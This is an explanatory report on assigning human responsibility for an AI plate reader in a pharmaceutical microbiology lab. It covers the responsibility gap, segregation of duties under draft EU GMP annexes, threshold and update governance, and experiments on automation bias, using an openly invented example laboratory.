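The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in 2004 and named it the responsibility gap. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) summarises the traditional position that the operator of an ordinary machine, such as a car, is responsible for what it does when it works as specified. If the machine is defective, the manufacturer is responsible. Both rules assume that somebody could control the machine or predict its behaviour. Matthias argued that a machine that learns breaks this assumption because its behaviour comes from its training. Neither the maker nor the operator can foresee that behaviour, and it would be unjust to hold people responsible for what they could neither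 foresee nor control. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his statement that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes society's choice as either banning such machines or accepting that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

Suppose the plate reader clears a contaminated plate. By Matthias's argument, its developers have a decent excuse because they never wrote a rule that failed. So do the analyst, who didn't train it, and the head of microbiology, who can't explain why it missed this colony when it found a similar one the day before.

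Some philosophers deny that the gap is a real problem, because existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty, according to the survey of the debate in *The Accountability Horizon* (2026). Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, cited in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), accept that some of these harms are nobody's fault. They ask instead whether the machine's level of risk was acceptable in the first place. Nyholm argues that AI systems almost always act in partnership with people, who share responsibility for what the partnership does. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) uses his account to explain why the AI can't carry that responsibility itself, because it would need to appreciate its reasons and be able to defend or change its actions in response to criticism. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by contrast, suggests making an AI itself the target of sanctions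 when it has no identifiable human owner. A laboratory has little use for that idea, because it knows who installed its equipment.

Matthias's argument is weakest where it moves from single outputs to the use of the machine as a whole. Nobody can predict which contaminated plate the reader will miss, but the laboratory expects it to miss 1.2 a month. People with the relevant figures decided to use it anyway, chose the threshold and arranged for an analyst to look at every plate. Similarly, a hospital pharmacist can't predict which patient will react badly to a drug, but still answers for how the pharmacy handles it.

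This reply doesn't close the gap completely. For example, the reader could miss a microbe that forms almost transparent colonies, which no reasonable test set would have included and no analyst would have seen. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for missing it. The company still needs someone to explain what happened, find the other affected plates and decide whether to keep using the reader, and it can assign those duties in advance. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports that Champagne and Tonkens argue that supervisors and users should take responsibility for the systems they deploy.

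The objection to this is that a willing volunteer may have no influence over the outcome. *The Start Button Problem* criticises accounts based on answering for an outcome because they give too little weight to who had the power to cause or prevent it. This is a serious worry for a laboratory, which could easily appoint a junior analyst to "take responsibility" for a reader they aren't allowed to question.

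*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) offers a better basis for choosing who answers for the decision. King, who built early robot scientists, says that responsibility should follow control, knowledge, the ability to prevent harm and formal duties, and that an organisation should map responsibilities before it deploys a system. The rules for drug, clinical and safety laboratories supply many of the formal duties. Laboratories can turn the other three criteria into practical tests.

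### Four tests for an appointment

The person named to answer for a final decision should have the authority to refuse the AI recommendation, because without it they don't control the decision. They also need competence in the subject and access to the evidence in the particular case to make an informed decision. Even with all of these, they can't prevent harm without enough time to examine the evidence.

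A candidate's authority can be tested by asking what would happen if they rejected a "no growth" verdict at five on a Friday afternoon, with a lorry waiting for the batch. If they would first have to ask the production manager, the production manager is making the decision. The Commission's GMP guidelines require people in responsible positions to have adequate authority and the heads of production and quality control to be independent of each other. That independence matters here because a refusal costs the production department money.

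A competent person could make the decision without the AI, at least well enough to recognise a bad recommendation. For plates, this means being able to tell a colony from a scratch and knowing which plate types the laboratory has tested the reader on. Annex 16 similarly requires Qualified Persons to know in detail the steps for which they take responsibility. Purolea's owner had full authority but would not have met this standard of competence.

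The access test concerns what the person can see when signing. The zero in a batch record isn't enough. A photograph is better, but if someone has already thrown the plate away, the analyst has only the image that the reader had, including any glare that hid the colony. The analyst needs the plate itself and its incubation record, as well as the image and the AI verdict.

Time is the easiest of the four to check, because it is mostly arithmetic. At 2,000 plates a month and 20 working days, the laboratory reads 100 plates a day. The reader clears about 93 of them and flags about 7. At 30 seconds for each cleared plate and two minutes for each flagged one, the analyst needs about an hour a day. That is manageable daily, but an analyst who leaves the week's plates until Friday will spend about five hours looking at almost identical dishes.

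Regulators limit workloads too. The Commission's guidelines warn against giving one person responsibilities so extensive that they put quality at risk, and the CLIA rules bar anyone from directing more than five laboratories. The OECD's *Frequently asked questions good laboratory practice* recommends considering workload and possible conflicts of interest before giving one person several GLP roles.

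The person appointed has to pass all four tests, because time to check a plate doesn't help someone who can't recognise a colony. The candidates to answer for recording a plate as "no growth" compare as follows.

| Candidate | Authority to refuse | Competence | Access to the evidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst on duty | Only if the procedure grants it | Yes, once qualified to read plates | Yes, including the plate | Yes, about an hour a day |
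| Head of microbiology | Yes | Yes | Yes, but has to go to the bench | No, not for 100 plates a day |
| Laboratory IT lead | Over the software, not the result | No | Images and logs | No |
| Qualified Person | Can refuse the whole batch | Depends on training | Batch record only | No |

The analyst is the best person to answer for the final decision, but only after the laboratory changes the first cell. Without that change, naming the analyst mainly determines who gets blamed when something goes wrong.

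### One person, two signatures or a committee

Naming one person gives an investigator someone to ask and gives that person a reason to review the decision carefully. The arrangement fails when the person is ill or on holiday, so it needs deputies who pass the same tests. It also depends heavily on one person's review.

The value of a second signature depends on what the second person does. With one analyst checking the cleared plates, an estimated 0.3 contaminated plates a month get through. If a second analyst independently examined every cleared plate and also caught three in four of the contaminated ones, that number would fall to 0.075, or about one a year. The second check would take another 15.5 hours a month and catch 0.225 more contaminated plates, which is about 69 hours per plate caught, compared with about 17 for the first analyst.

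Even that is optimistic, because a colony that one analyst overlooks is probably faint or close to the rim, and the next analyst is more likely than usual to overlook it too. If the second person sees only the completed record, the number getting through stays at 0.3, because the record shows a zero whether the colony was missed or never there. Each signer may also be less careful because the other one is there.

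Two signatures make more sense when they mean different things, such as when one person signs that the plate was clean and another that the record is complete. Similarly, when Qualified Persons share responsibility for a batch, European rules require all of them to formally agree to a document that sets out the division. The AI Act requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems, where a mistake could lead to action against the wrong person. A laboratory might reserve double reading for a few plates where a mistake would be comparably serious, such as those from the area where it fills sterile injections.

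ADLM recommends assigning responsibility for AI explicitly "to qualified individuals or governance committees". A committee is useful for deciding whether to adopt the plate reader, because few people know enough about the microbiology, software, statistics and money involved. It doesn't suit decisions about individual plates, because it can't read 100 of them a day.

A committee also makes it harder to find out who was responsible. Five members may approve a validation report that each assumes another has read. One remedy is to have the committee advise and a named person decide, and to record any disagreement in the minutes. In the plate laboratory, a committee could review the evidence for a new threshold, but the head of microbiology would sign the approval and have to explain it afterwards.

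### The appointment for the plate laboratory

The invented laboratory might write the following appointment for its first two register entries. The names are invented too.

| Item | Text of the appointment |
|---|---|
| Decision | Record a monitoring plate as "growth" or "no growth" after the AI reader has classified it |
| Accountable person | The analyst who examines the plate and signs its record. From 4 January 2027 the authorised analysts are Tom Hadley, Irena Marek and Joan Whitlock. The roster names one of them for each day |
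| Deputies | The analyst on the roster may hand over only to another authorised analyst, who then signs in their own name |
| Authority | The analyst may reject any AI verdict, hold any plate and stop using the reader for the day without asking permission. Production staff may not ask an analyst to change a reading |
| Competence | Each analyst has passed a plate-reading test without the AI's help in the past 12 months and knows which plate types the reader's intended use covers |
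| Evidence | The analyst has the plate, its incubation record, the reader's image and verdict, and the threshold in use. Nobody discards a plate before the analyst signs |
| Time | The roster allows one hour for every 100 plates, up to 200 plates per analyst per day. Plates above that limit go to another authorised analyst or wait |
| Outside this appointment | Ruth Pickering, head of microbiology, answers for the intended use, the threshold and the expected number of missed plates. The quality unit answers for batch release |
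| Approval | Ruth Pickering signs as process owner, and a named member of the quality unit approves |

Many companies would write something shorter, such as "Quality control is responsible for reviewing AI outputs," which would be true whether someone had examined the plate or only clicked through a list of results.

The limit of 200 plates is a judgment call. After a long holiday the laboratory might have 400 plates waiting, which would take one analyst four hours to read. Under the limit, Pickering must find a second analyst or delay some results, and production will complain about the delay. She should agree on the limit with production before the first holiday, because an analyst with plates waiting will find it hard to negotiate.

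The appointment makes different people answer for two kinds of missed plate. If Hadley signs "no growth" for a plate with an obvious colony, he has to explain why. But even if every analyst follows the procedure, the laboratory's own figures predict that about four contaminated plates will get through in a year (0.3 × 12 = 3.6). Pickering accepted those figures when she approved the reader, so she should explain them to an inspector, and she can't do so by pointing to the analysts' signatures.

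## Separating the scientific reviewer from the system owner

Tom Hadley can answer for his plate readings, and Ruth Pickering for the number of missed plates she accepted, only while the AI reader works as it did when she approved it. Neither of them runs the software. The laboratory IT lead, as system owner, installs new versions and holds the administrator's password, and so could change how the reader works. Companies handle this problem with segregation of duties, dividing a task so that nobody can both make a change and approve it.

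Inspectors may well ask how a company has separated these roles. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), a law firm's webinar announcement, lists "who holds authority for model changes and decision making" among the questions a factory may face.

### Two conflicts of interest

The first conflict concerns the IT lead. The European Commission's draft Annex 11 expects a company to oversee its IT department through service-level agreements and performance indicators. In practice these tend to measure availability and response times, so a plate reader with a smudged lens can meet every target while clearing contaminated plates. The IT lead may also have promised the finance director that the reader will save analysts' time. Those savings grow when the reader flags fewer plates, whether because it has improved or because it has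 begun missing small colonies. Even an honest person in that position shouldn't decide alone whether the output is scientifically sound.

*Activity 2*, a role-playing exercise for clinical laboratories, shows how differently the parties can judge the same project. Participants plan the introduction of a model that detects blood samples contaminated with intravenous fluid. The IT group would refuse the model for security holes, poor integration with existing systems or too much upkeep. Only the laboratory group lists insufficient validation and poor clinical performance. This is teaching material rather than a study of real hospitals, but a model could meet all the IT group's criteria and still give wrong answers.

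The second conflict arises when someone with administrator rights wants a particular result. An analyst might find a faint mark on a plate from the room where the company fills injections, knowing that calling it growth would start a long investigation. The analyst could raise the threshold, run the image again, get "no growth" and restore the setting. Even someone with no intention of falsifying a result understandably wants fewer false flags after dismissing 98 a month, and a production manager waiting for a batch has a stronger motive to reduce them.

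When an analyst overrules the reader, the override is recorded with the analyst's name, but the records of plates affected by a threshold change don't show the change or who made it.

Under the draft Annex 11, people who do GMP work have no administrative privileges, and nobody has more access than their job requires. If a system's audit trail can be switched off at all, only an administrator with no GMP duties may do so. The European Commission's text in force is less specific. It requires appropriate access and defined responsibilities for everyone, so a company that separates the roles now is doing more than Annex 11 requires. Under both versions, the process owner, the system owner and IT should also cooperate closely, which is sensible because the analysts see the odd results and the IT lead sees the error logs.

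### The responsibility matrix

The matrix below applies to a company that bought its reader from a supplier, which trained the model, and that employs a data scientist to test it. Each row has one accountable role. "Approves" means the role can block the decision.

| Task | Process owner | System owner | Scientific reviewer | Data scientist | Quality unit | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
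| Intended use | Accountable | Advises | Advises | Advises | Approves | Discloses known limits |
| Acceptance criteria | Accountable | Informed | Advises | Advises on sample size | Approves | Informed |
| Test data | Lists the plate types to include | Runs access controls | Labels the plates | Accountable | Audits | No access |
| Decision threshold | Accountable | Enters the approved value | Advises, can't change it | Calculates the effects | Approves | May propose a value |
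| Access rights | Confirms who needs access | Accountable | Ordinary user | Test copy only | Reviews the log | Supervised access only |
| Accepting a new version | Accountable | Lists technical changes | Examines disputed plates | Retests | Approves | Discloses changes |
| Installing a version | Informed | Accountable | Checks the version on screen | Informed | Reviews the log | Can't install it |
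| Performance monitoring | Accountable | Reports faults | Records the reader's errors | Calculates trends | Receives the same figures | Reports faults found elsewhere |
| Stopping the reader | May stop it | May stop it | Accountable | May ask for a stop | May stop it | Warns of faults |
| Restarting the reader | Accountable | Repairs it | Advises | Retests if necessary | Approves | Helps with repairs |
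| Individual results | Sees patterns | No access to change them | Accountable | No access to change them | Reviews them with the batch | No access |

The first two rows follow PIC/S's draft Annex 22, with Pickering in the role of process subject matter expert. ISPE asked the drafters to delete the sentence about acceptance criteria, arguing that regulators should state what they require and let companies decide how to do it. It also asked them to define "subject matter expert", which would help more, because a company could otherwise give the title to a data scientist who has never read a plate. If the final text omits the sentence, a laboratory should still write down who sets the acceptance criteria, or it may end up using those in the supplier's brochure.

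Intended use needs an owner who monitors where and how the tool is used, as well as changes to the software. The drug company whose deviation classifier failed at a packaging site had started using the existing version there, so a system owner who tracked only versions would have missed the change. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

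The PIC/S draft would keep the people who develop and train a model away from the examples used for its final test, and would require records of who opened them and how often each set has been used. The data scientist can hold the test plates here because the supplier trained the model. If the company had trained it, the quality unit or another independent person would have to hold them. *Activity 2* makes the data science group responsible for developing, validating and monitoring the model, which wouldn't meet the draft's condition if the same people also ran the final test.

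The laboratory could also spoil its own test by accident. Suppose an analyst complains to the supplier about missed colonies and attaches 20 images from the test set. The supplier adds them to its training data, and the next version finds the missed colonies in all 20. The laboratory would then record an improvement that might not extend to other plates.

Two practical guides conflict with parts of the access row. *The GAMP5 System Owner and Process Owner and Beyond* makes the system owner responsible for user privileges but also lists administration among the process owner's duties. Under the draft Annex 11, Pickering couldn't be an administrator, because she does GMP work. The other conflict is over who reviews the audit trail. The draft calls for reviewers who weren't directly involved in the activity, and ISPE (2025) warned that a company could use this wording to make IT review a laboratory's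 audit trail. An IT reviewer can see that someone changed a count from 1 to 0, but can't judge whether the mark was a scratch. The plate laboratory avoids this problem by having a second analyst review changes to readings and the quality unit review changes to settings, including those the IT lead made.

Pickering is accountable for six of the eleven rows, which is a lot given that she also has a budget and presumably wants the reader to succeed. The quality unit can block five of those decisions. For the sixth, performance monitoring, the data scientist sends the figures to the quality unit and Pickering at the same time, so she can't withhold a bad month's results.

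### Who sets the threshold

The reader scores each image from 0 to 1, and the laboratory has set the threshold at 0.30. A higher threshold produces fewer false flags and more missed colonies.

The process owner should choose the setting, because the acceptable number of missed plates depends on what a missed colony could do to a patient and on whether anything later in the process would catch it. Other people also have a plausible claim to the decision. The supplier knows the model best and ships it with a default, the data scientist can calculate what each setting would do, the IT lead has the password, and the analysts have to deal with the false flags. However, none of this establishes how many missed plates are acceptable.

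Neither draft names an owner for the threshold, though PIC/S would require the threshold to be appropriate. The closest provision in the draft Annex 11 is about alarms. It requires a company to justify its alarm limits and allows only users with the right privileges to change them, following an approved procedure. This controls changes to a limit after it has been set, but doesn't specify who should set it.

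The quality unit could reasonably choose the threshold, since it is independent of production and gains nothing when the reader flags fewer plates. But then nobody independent would be left to reject the choice. Its staff might also set the threshold so low that the reader flagged half the plates, because they would be blamed for a contaminated batch but wouldn't have to examine the plates it flagged.

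The IT lead enters the value that Pickering has signed and the quality unit has approved. PIC/S would also require measures to detect unauthorised changes. One inexpensive measure is to show the version and threshold beside every result and keep the approved values on a card at the bench. Each morning, the system can also calculate the model file's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the approved one.

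### Who watches for drift

Drift is a gradual change in a model's performance or in the images it receives. Responsibility for it is hard to assign because someone outside the laboratory often causes it. Maintenance staff look after the lamp, purchasing staff choose the brand of plate, and production staff decide how to clean the room. Each may make a change that is harmless on its own. Under the draft Annex 11, periodic reviews should therefore consider the combined effect of several changes, such as slightly darker images and a new brand of paler gel. Pickering is best placed to notice the combination, provided purchasing tells her about the gel.

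The drafts require monitoring but do not assign it to anyone. ISPE proposed merging the draft's two monitoring clauses and suggested software that alerts experts when a measure passes a set limit. The alerts would save time, but someone would still have to choose the limit, which is harder than it seems.

In the plate laboratory, analysts record each contaminated plate they catch after the reader has cleared it. If there are 40 contaminated plates a month and analysts catch three in four of those the reader misses, they record an average of 0.9 a month at the reader's usual detection rate and 3 a month if detection falls to 90%. Suppose Pickering orders an investigation whenever they record three or more in a month. If errors are independent, a reader performing as usual would set off a false alarm in about 6% of months, while one that had fallen to 90% would set off an alarm in nearly 60%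 of months. The chance of no alarm would be about 40% in the first month of poor performance and about 17% over the first two months.

A limit of two would catch the decline sooner but cause a false alarm roughly every four or five months. The data scientist can supply these figures, but Pickering has to choose the limit, for the same reason she chooses the threshold.

Another weakness of the count is that it depends on the analysts' attention. If they stop looking carefully at cleared plates, they record fewer errors, and the reader appears to improve. Stockton and colleagues make the same point about human corrections in general, which may fall because the model is better or because people are less careful. The data scientist should report the count along with any changes in the roster and workload, and check any fall before treating it as good news.

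### Who may switch the reader off

The analyst on duty is the first to see a dark image or 50 identical results in a row, and the appointment already allows them to stop the reader without asking permission. The IT lead needs the same power in case of a cyberattack, and the quality unit needs it in case an investigation casts doubt on the results.

Switching off isn't automatically the safe choice. Suppose analysts working without the reader would find 95% of contaminated plates, so that 2 of the 40 got through each month. With the reader working normally the figure is 0.3, leaving aside any real colonies that analysts wrongly dismiss. Even with detection down to 90%, the reader and the analysts together would let through about 1, which is still better than the analysts alone. (The 95% is invented, and a laboratory that has never measured its analysts can't make this comparison.)

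The right person to decide therefore depends on the kind of failure. Stopping the reader for one day adds about 0.085 missed plates, or one for every 12 such days, so an analyst who suspects a fault should stop it without worrying about being wrong. Judging a slow decline requires comparing rates over several weeks, which Pickering can do but an analyst at the bench can't.

Restarting the reader is a separate decision because the pressure is reversed. After a few days without it, production wants its results and the IT lead wants the availability figures to recover. Pickering must decide, with the quality unit's approval, whether the repair has restored the performance she originally accepted. She also needs a deadline, say three working days, for either restarting the reader or explaining in writing why it should stay off, because a month-long stop results in about 1.7 missed plates.

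Stopping the system is only practical if the laboratory can carry on without it. The European Commission's 2011 text requires a fallback for critical processes, such as a manual method, which the company should document and test. At this laboratory, analysts already look at every plate and pass a yearly reading test without the AI. A laboratory whose analysts looked only at flagged plates would need 15.5 more hours of their time a month if it stopped the system, and might keep using a system it doubted because it had nobody to read the plates instead.

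### What the supplier has to agree to in advance

A company stays accountable for a system that its supplier tests or runs, so the draft Annex 11 would require a contract between them. The contract would cover, among other things, the documents the supplier provides, incident reporting, audits, help during inspections, and the company's chance to test new versions before release. The company would also need an exit plan that leaves it in control of its data. Internal IT departments would work under approved procedures covering the same points.

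ISPE objected to much of this. It wanted the contract clause deleted because another chapter of the GMP guidelines already covers outsourcing. It also argued that suppliers often keep the detailed evidence in their own quality systems, where it is most useful. If the company copies a supplier's specification into its own files, ISPE argued, the copy soon goes out of date. ISPE would let the company refer to the supplier's document instead and, at every change and periodic review, check that it still applies.

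That is a fair solution for ordinary software, and the plate laboratory doesn't need its own copy of a 200-page specification. But it works only if the supplier tells the company about each change. A supplier may regard a new default threshold as a minor improvement and leave it out of the release notes. The laboratory's contract should therefore cover the following points.

- The supplier gives 30 days' notice of a new version and lists any changes to the model, the training data, the image processing and the default threshold.
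- The company gets a test copy first and may keep using the old version for 12 months.
- The supplier can't install software or change settings remotely without the IT lead present.
- Security fixes come separately from changes to the model.
- The supplier reports serious faults found at other customers within two working days.
- The supplier doesn't train on the company's images without written consent.

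A small customer may not get all of these terms. The third matters most, because a laboratory that controls installation can at least refuse an update it doesn't understand. The terms govern conduct before an error and don't settle who pays after one, which is a separate legal question.

### A supplier update that changes the threshold

In February 2027 the supplier offers version 3.2 of the reader to replace version 3.1. In the notes, the supplier describes it as more accurate and lists a new default threshold of 0.45. Pickering's acceptance criteria require the reader to find at least 95% of test plates with growth and to clear at least 90% of those without. The test set has 200 plates with growth and 1,000 without.

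| Date | Who acts | What they do | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Supplier | Sends a test copy and a list of changes | IT lead |
| 2 February | IT lead | Confirms that the working reader can't update itself, and opens a change record | Ruth Pickering |
| 4 February | Ruth Pickering | Orders a retest and confirms the existing acceptance criteria before anyone sees results | Data scientist |
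| 9 February | Data scientist | Tests version 3.2 at 0.30 and 0.45, and sends the results to Pickering and the quality unit | Irena Marek |
| 11 February | Irena Marek, analyst | Examines the plates missed only at 0.45 | Ruth Pickering |
| 12 February | Ruth Pickering | Accepts version 3.2, rejects the new threshold and records her reasons | Quality unit |
| 16 February | Quality unit | Checks that the test followed its plan, and approves the change | IT lead |
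| 17 February | IT lead | Installs version 3.2, sets it to 0.30 and keeps version 3.1 available | Analysts |
| 18 February | Tom Hadley | Compares the version and threshold on the screen with the approved values before reading the first plate | Ruth Pickering, if they differ |

At a threshold of 0.30, version 3.2 detects 194 of the 200 plates with growth (97%) and clears 950 of the 1,000 without growth (95%), so it meets both criteria. At 0.45, it detects only 180 (90%) but clears 990 (99%). Marek examines the 14 plates detected only at the lower threshold and reports that most have small colonies close to the rim, which analysts also tend to overlook.

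The supplier's description was true. On the laboratory's monthly mix of plates, the new threshold would raise overall accuracy from 95% to nearly 99%, and the share of flags that are correct from 28% to about 65%. Analysts would examine 81 fewer flags a month and save about two hours. But the reader would miss more contaminated plates. Even if analysts still caught three in four of them, about eight more a year would get through, and Marek's report suggests that the analysts would do worse. An IT lead deciding alone would see better accuracy, fewer complaints and less work for analysts, and could reasonably have installed the update with its default setting.

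The two hours could also have tempted Pickering. She had confirmed the criteria before the test, so accepting 0.45 would have meant lowering them afterwards and asking the quality unit to agree. PIC/S would require the company to document, investigate and justify any failure to meet acceptance criteria.

The process takes 16 days, which is too long if the update fixes a serious security flaw. The draft Annex 11 would require companies to install critical security patches quickly, in some cases immediately, while the draft Annex 22 would require them to assess whether each change to the system requires retesting. These requirements conflict when an update combines a patch with a new model. To resolve the conflict, a company can isolate the unpatched system from its networks, as the draft Annex 11 allows. The IT lead would disconnect the reader on the first day, and analysts would transfer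 its results by hand, with a second check, until Pickering had finished testing. This would be tedious for two weeks, but the lab would avoid leaving an insecure reader on the network or relying on an untested one.

### When one person holds both roles

A small laboratory may have one microbiologist who reads the plates and also has the administrator's password, because nobody else knows how the plate reader works. The draft Annex 11 makes no exception for small companies in its rule on administrative privileges, but it allows alternative practices that a company has shown to give at least the same level of control.

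PIC/S is more flexible about test data. Where an organisation can't keep its testers and developers apart, PIC/S allows someone who may have seen the test data to work on training the model, as long as they work with a colleague who hasn't seen it (the four-eyes principle). ISPE's proposed wording would bar testers from development and developers from the test data. It has no such exception, so a company with only one data scientist could find it difficult to comply.

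The most effective remedy is to have someone other than the microbiologist hold the password, which costs almost nothing. The holder doesn't need to understand microbiology, since the microbiologist can stand beside them and explain which menu to open. An office manager or an IT colleague at another site can log in, enter the value from a signed form and log out, and has no stake in whether a particular plate is clean.

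If that is impossible, the microbiologist should have two accounts, an ordinary one for reading plates and an administrator's account for approved changes only. This doesn't separate the roles, but it makes every use of the administrator's account easy to spot in the log. Someone from the quality unit, which even a small drug company must have, should compare the log with the approved changes each week. To prevent an analyst from changing the threshold to clear a particular plate, the laboratory can also forbid changes to it while a doubtful plate is waiting for a decision, and have approved changes take effect the next morning.

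A laboratory shouldn't let the same person sign both boxes of the form, or expect performance monitoring to make up for the missing separation. If it reads 300 plates a month and 2% carry growth, 6 are contaminated. A threshold change that cut detection from 97% to 90% would raise the reader's misses from about 0.2 a month to 0.6, and it could take a year or more to distinguish that increase from bad luck. Comparing the threshold on the screen with the approved number takes a few seconds and would reveal the change the same day.

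## Making human review effective

Ruth Pickering accepted the plate reader assuming that her analysts catch three in four of the contaminated plates it wrongly clears. The appointment gives them the authority, competence, evidence and time to do so, but a reviewer can have all four and still accept the reader's mistakes. Nobody in the laboratory has measured how many of these plates the analysts catch.

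The number of the reader's 1.2 monthly misses that get through depends on the analyst's catch rate, the share of wrongly cleared plates on which the analyst finds growth. At a catch rate of 90%, for example, 1.2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.12 misses get through each month.

| Review of cleared plates | Still missed per month | Still missed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst catches 90% | 0.12 | 1.4 |
| Analyst catches 75% (Pickering's assumption) | 0.3 | 3.6 |
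| Analyst catches 50% | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| None: the analyst sees only flagged plates | 1.2 | 14.4 |

If the catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, five times as many contaminated plates get through. The paperwork would not show the change, because the analysts would still spend 15.5 hours a month on cleared plates and sign for every one.

The analysts also have few errors to find. Three of them share the roster, so each gets a wrongly cleared plate about once every two and a half months, after looking at about 1,550 clean ones.

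Human review can also add errors. The reader correctly flags 38.8 contaminated plates a month. An analyst who dismissed one in 32 of them as a scratch or a bubble would miss 1.2 a month, as many as the reader itself misses.

### What experiments have found

Pathologists do work similar to plate reading, and they have taken part in some of the more careful experiments on automation bias. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants first worked unaided, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side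 of 25%, the minimum a sample needs for one type of DNA sequencing.

Without the countdown, AI advice reduced participants' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants switched to the AI's side of the 25% line. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The researchers calculated their 7% automation-bias rate by dividing those 38 reversals by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right. The chance that an expert gives up a correct answer for a wrong AI output must therefore be higher than 7%. However, no group repeated the task without the AI, so in some of the 38 cases the expert may just have had second thoughts about a borderline sample.

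*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a fuller analysis of the same data, measured anchoring, the pull of a number someone has already seen. In its statistical model, participants gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's when making their final estimate. The pull was weaker, but still present, when the AI's advice was poor. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

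A specialist looking at an image beside a machine's answer is in much the same position as Tom Hadley with a plate, but Hadley gives a yes-or-no verdict and can pick up the plate itself. The AI in the experiment also made substantial errors on about half the images, so participants had more reason to distrust it than they would a reader that is right 95% of the time.

Other researchers have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives these results for the share of mammograms rated correctly:

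| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. AI suggestions probably also influence people more when they choose a category on a graded scale than when they decide whether a colony is present. Still, the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that seniority solves the problem. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes carcinomas that pathologists missed because of AI assistance and identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable.

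The most reassuring evidence comes from a randomised trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which pathologists read lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Accuracy improved more often than it fell. It fell in 32 readings, 12 of which met a strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. Because the AI was rarely wrong, this trial resembles routine laboratory work more than the other experiments do, although its participants presumably knew that someone would check their answers.

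Reviewers could be catching well below 90% of AI errors, even though 12 is only 10% of 120. The 12 count only harm that the AI caused. They leave out AI errors on difficult slides that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway, even though those errors also went uncorrected.

Language models can supply reasons along with an answer, which raises a slightly different problem. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

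The citations affected changes to both right and wrong answers. When the model was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a citation supported it and in 34% if they didn't. When the model was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support for the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 with it. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the support at random. Answering multiple-choice questions is also unlike reading plates. It is closer to a chemist asking a language model why a result is out of specification and getting a fluent explanation with three references.

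Trials with GPT-4 have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which access to the model didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and another in which physicians using it managed patients better but took longer.

In most of these experiments, people did better with AI than without it, so the results don't support removing it. The plate laboratory also can't use them to estimate how often its own reviewers would catch wrong advice, because experts resisted it most of the time in some experiments and hardly at all in others, depending on the task, the AI and the people.

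### Why the two error rates can't be multiplied

A proposal to buy the plate reader might calculate the combined miss rate as follows. The reader misses 3% of contaminated plates and an analyst working alone misses 5%, so together they miss 0.03 × 0.05, or 0.15%. With 40 contaminated plates a month, that is 0.06 missed plates a month, or fewer than one a year.

This is correct only if the analyst's 5% also applies to the plates that the reader missed. The second number in the calculation should be the analyst's chance of missing a contaminated plate when the reader has already missed it and the screen shows "no growth". There are two reasons to expect that chance to be much higher than 5%.

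Some plates are hard for both the AI reader and the analyst. Suppose half the plates the reader misses have small colonies close to the rim, which an analyst finds 60% of the time, and the other half have ordinary colonies, which an analyst finds 95% of the time. The analyst then catches 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95, or about 78%, of the plates the reader misses, even without seeing the reader's verdict. Both miss about 0.27 plates a month, more than four times the figure in the proposal.

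The other reason is that an analyst who has just read the verdict "no growth" may look less carefully or mistake a faint mark for a scratch. If this lowers the catch rate to 50%, 0.6 plates a month will get through review, ten times the figure in the proposal. Hiding the verdict would remove this influence, but it wouldn't make the colonies at the rim easier to see.

### Changing how analysts review

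The change that adds the least work is to have the analyst judge each plate before seeing the AI output. Hadley would examine the plate, enter "growth" or "no growth", and only then see the reader's result. He already examines every plate, so the extra work is mainly the entry. At five seconds each, 2,000 entries a month would take about 2.8 hours.

The evidence for having reviewers answer before they see the AI's recommendation is decent but not conclusive. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that some physicians followed incorrect suggestions, particularly when they saw them early and had little help interpreting them. But in a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.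 In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians answered first, yet they still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the model wrongly disagreed. Answering first therefore doesn't help much if reviewers can change their answers unnoticed.

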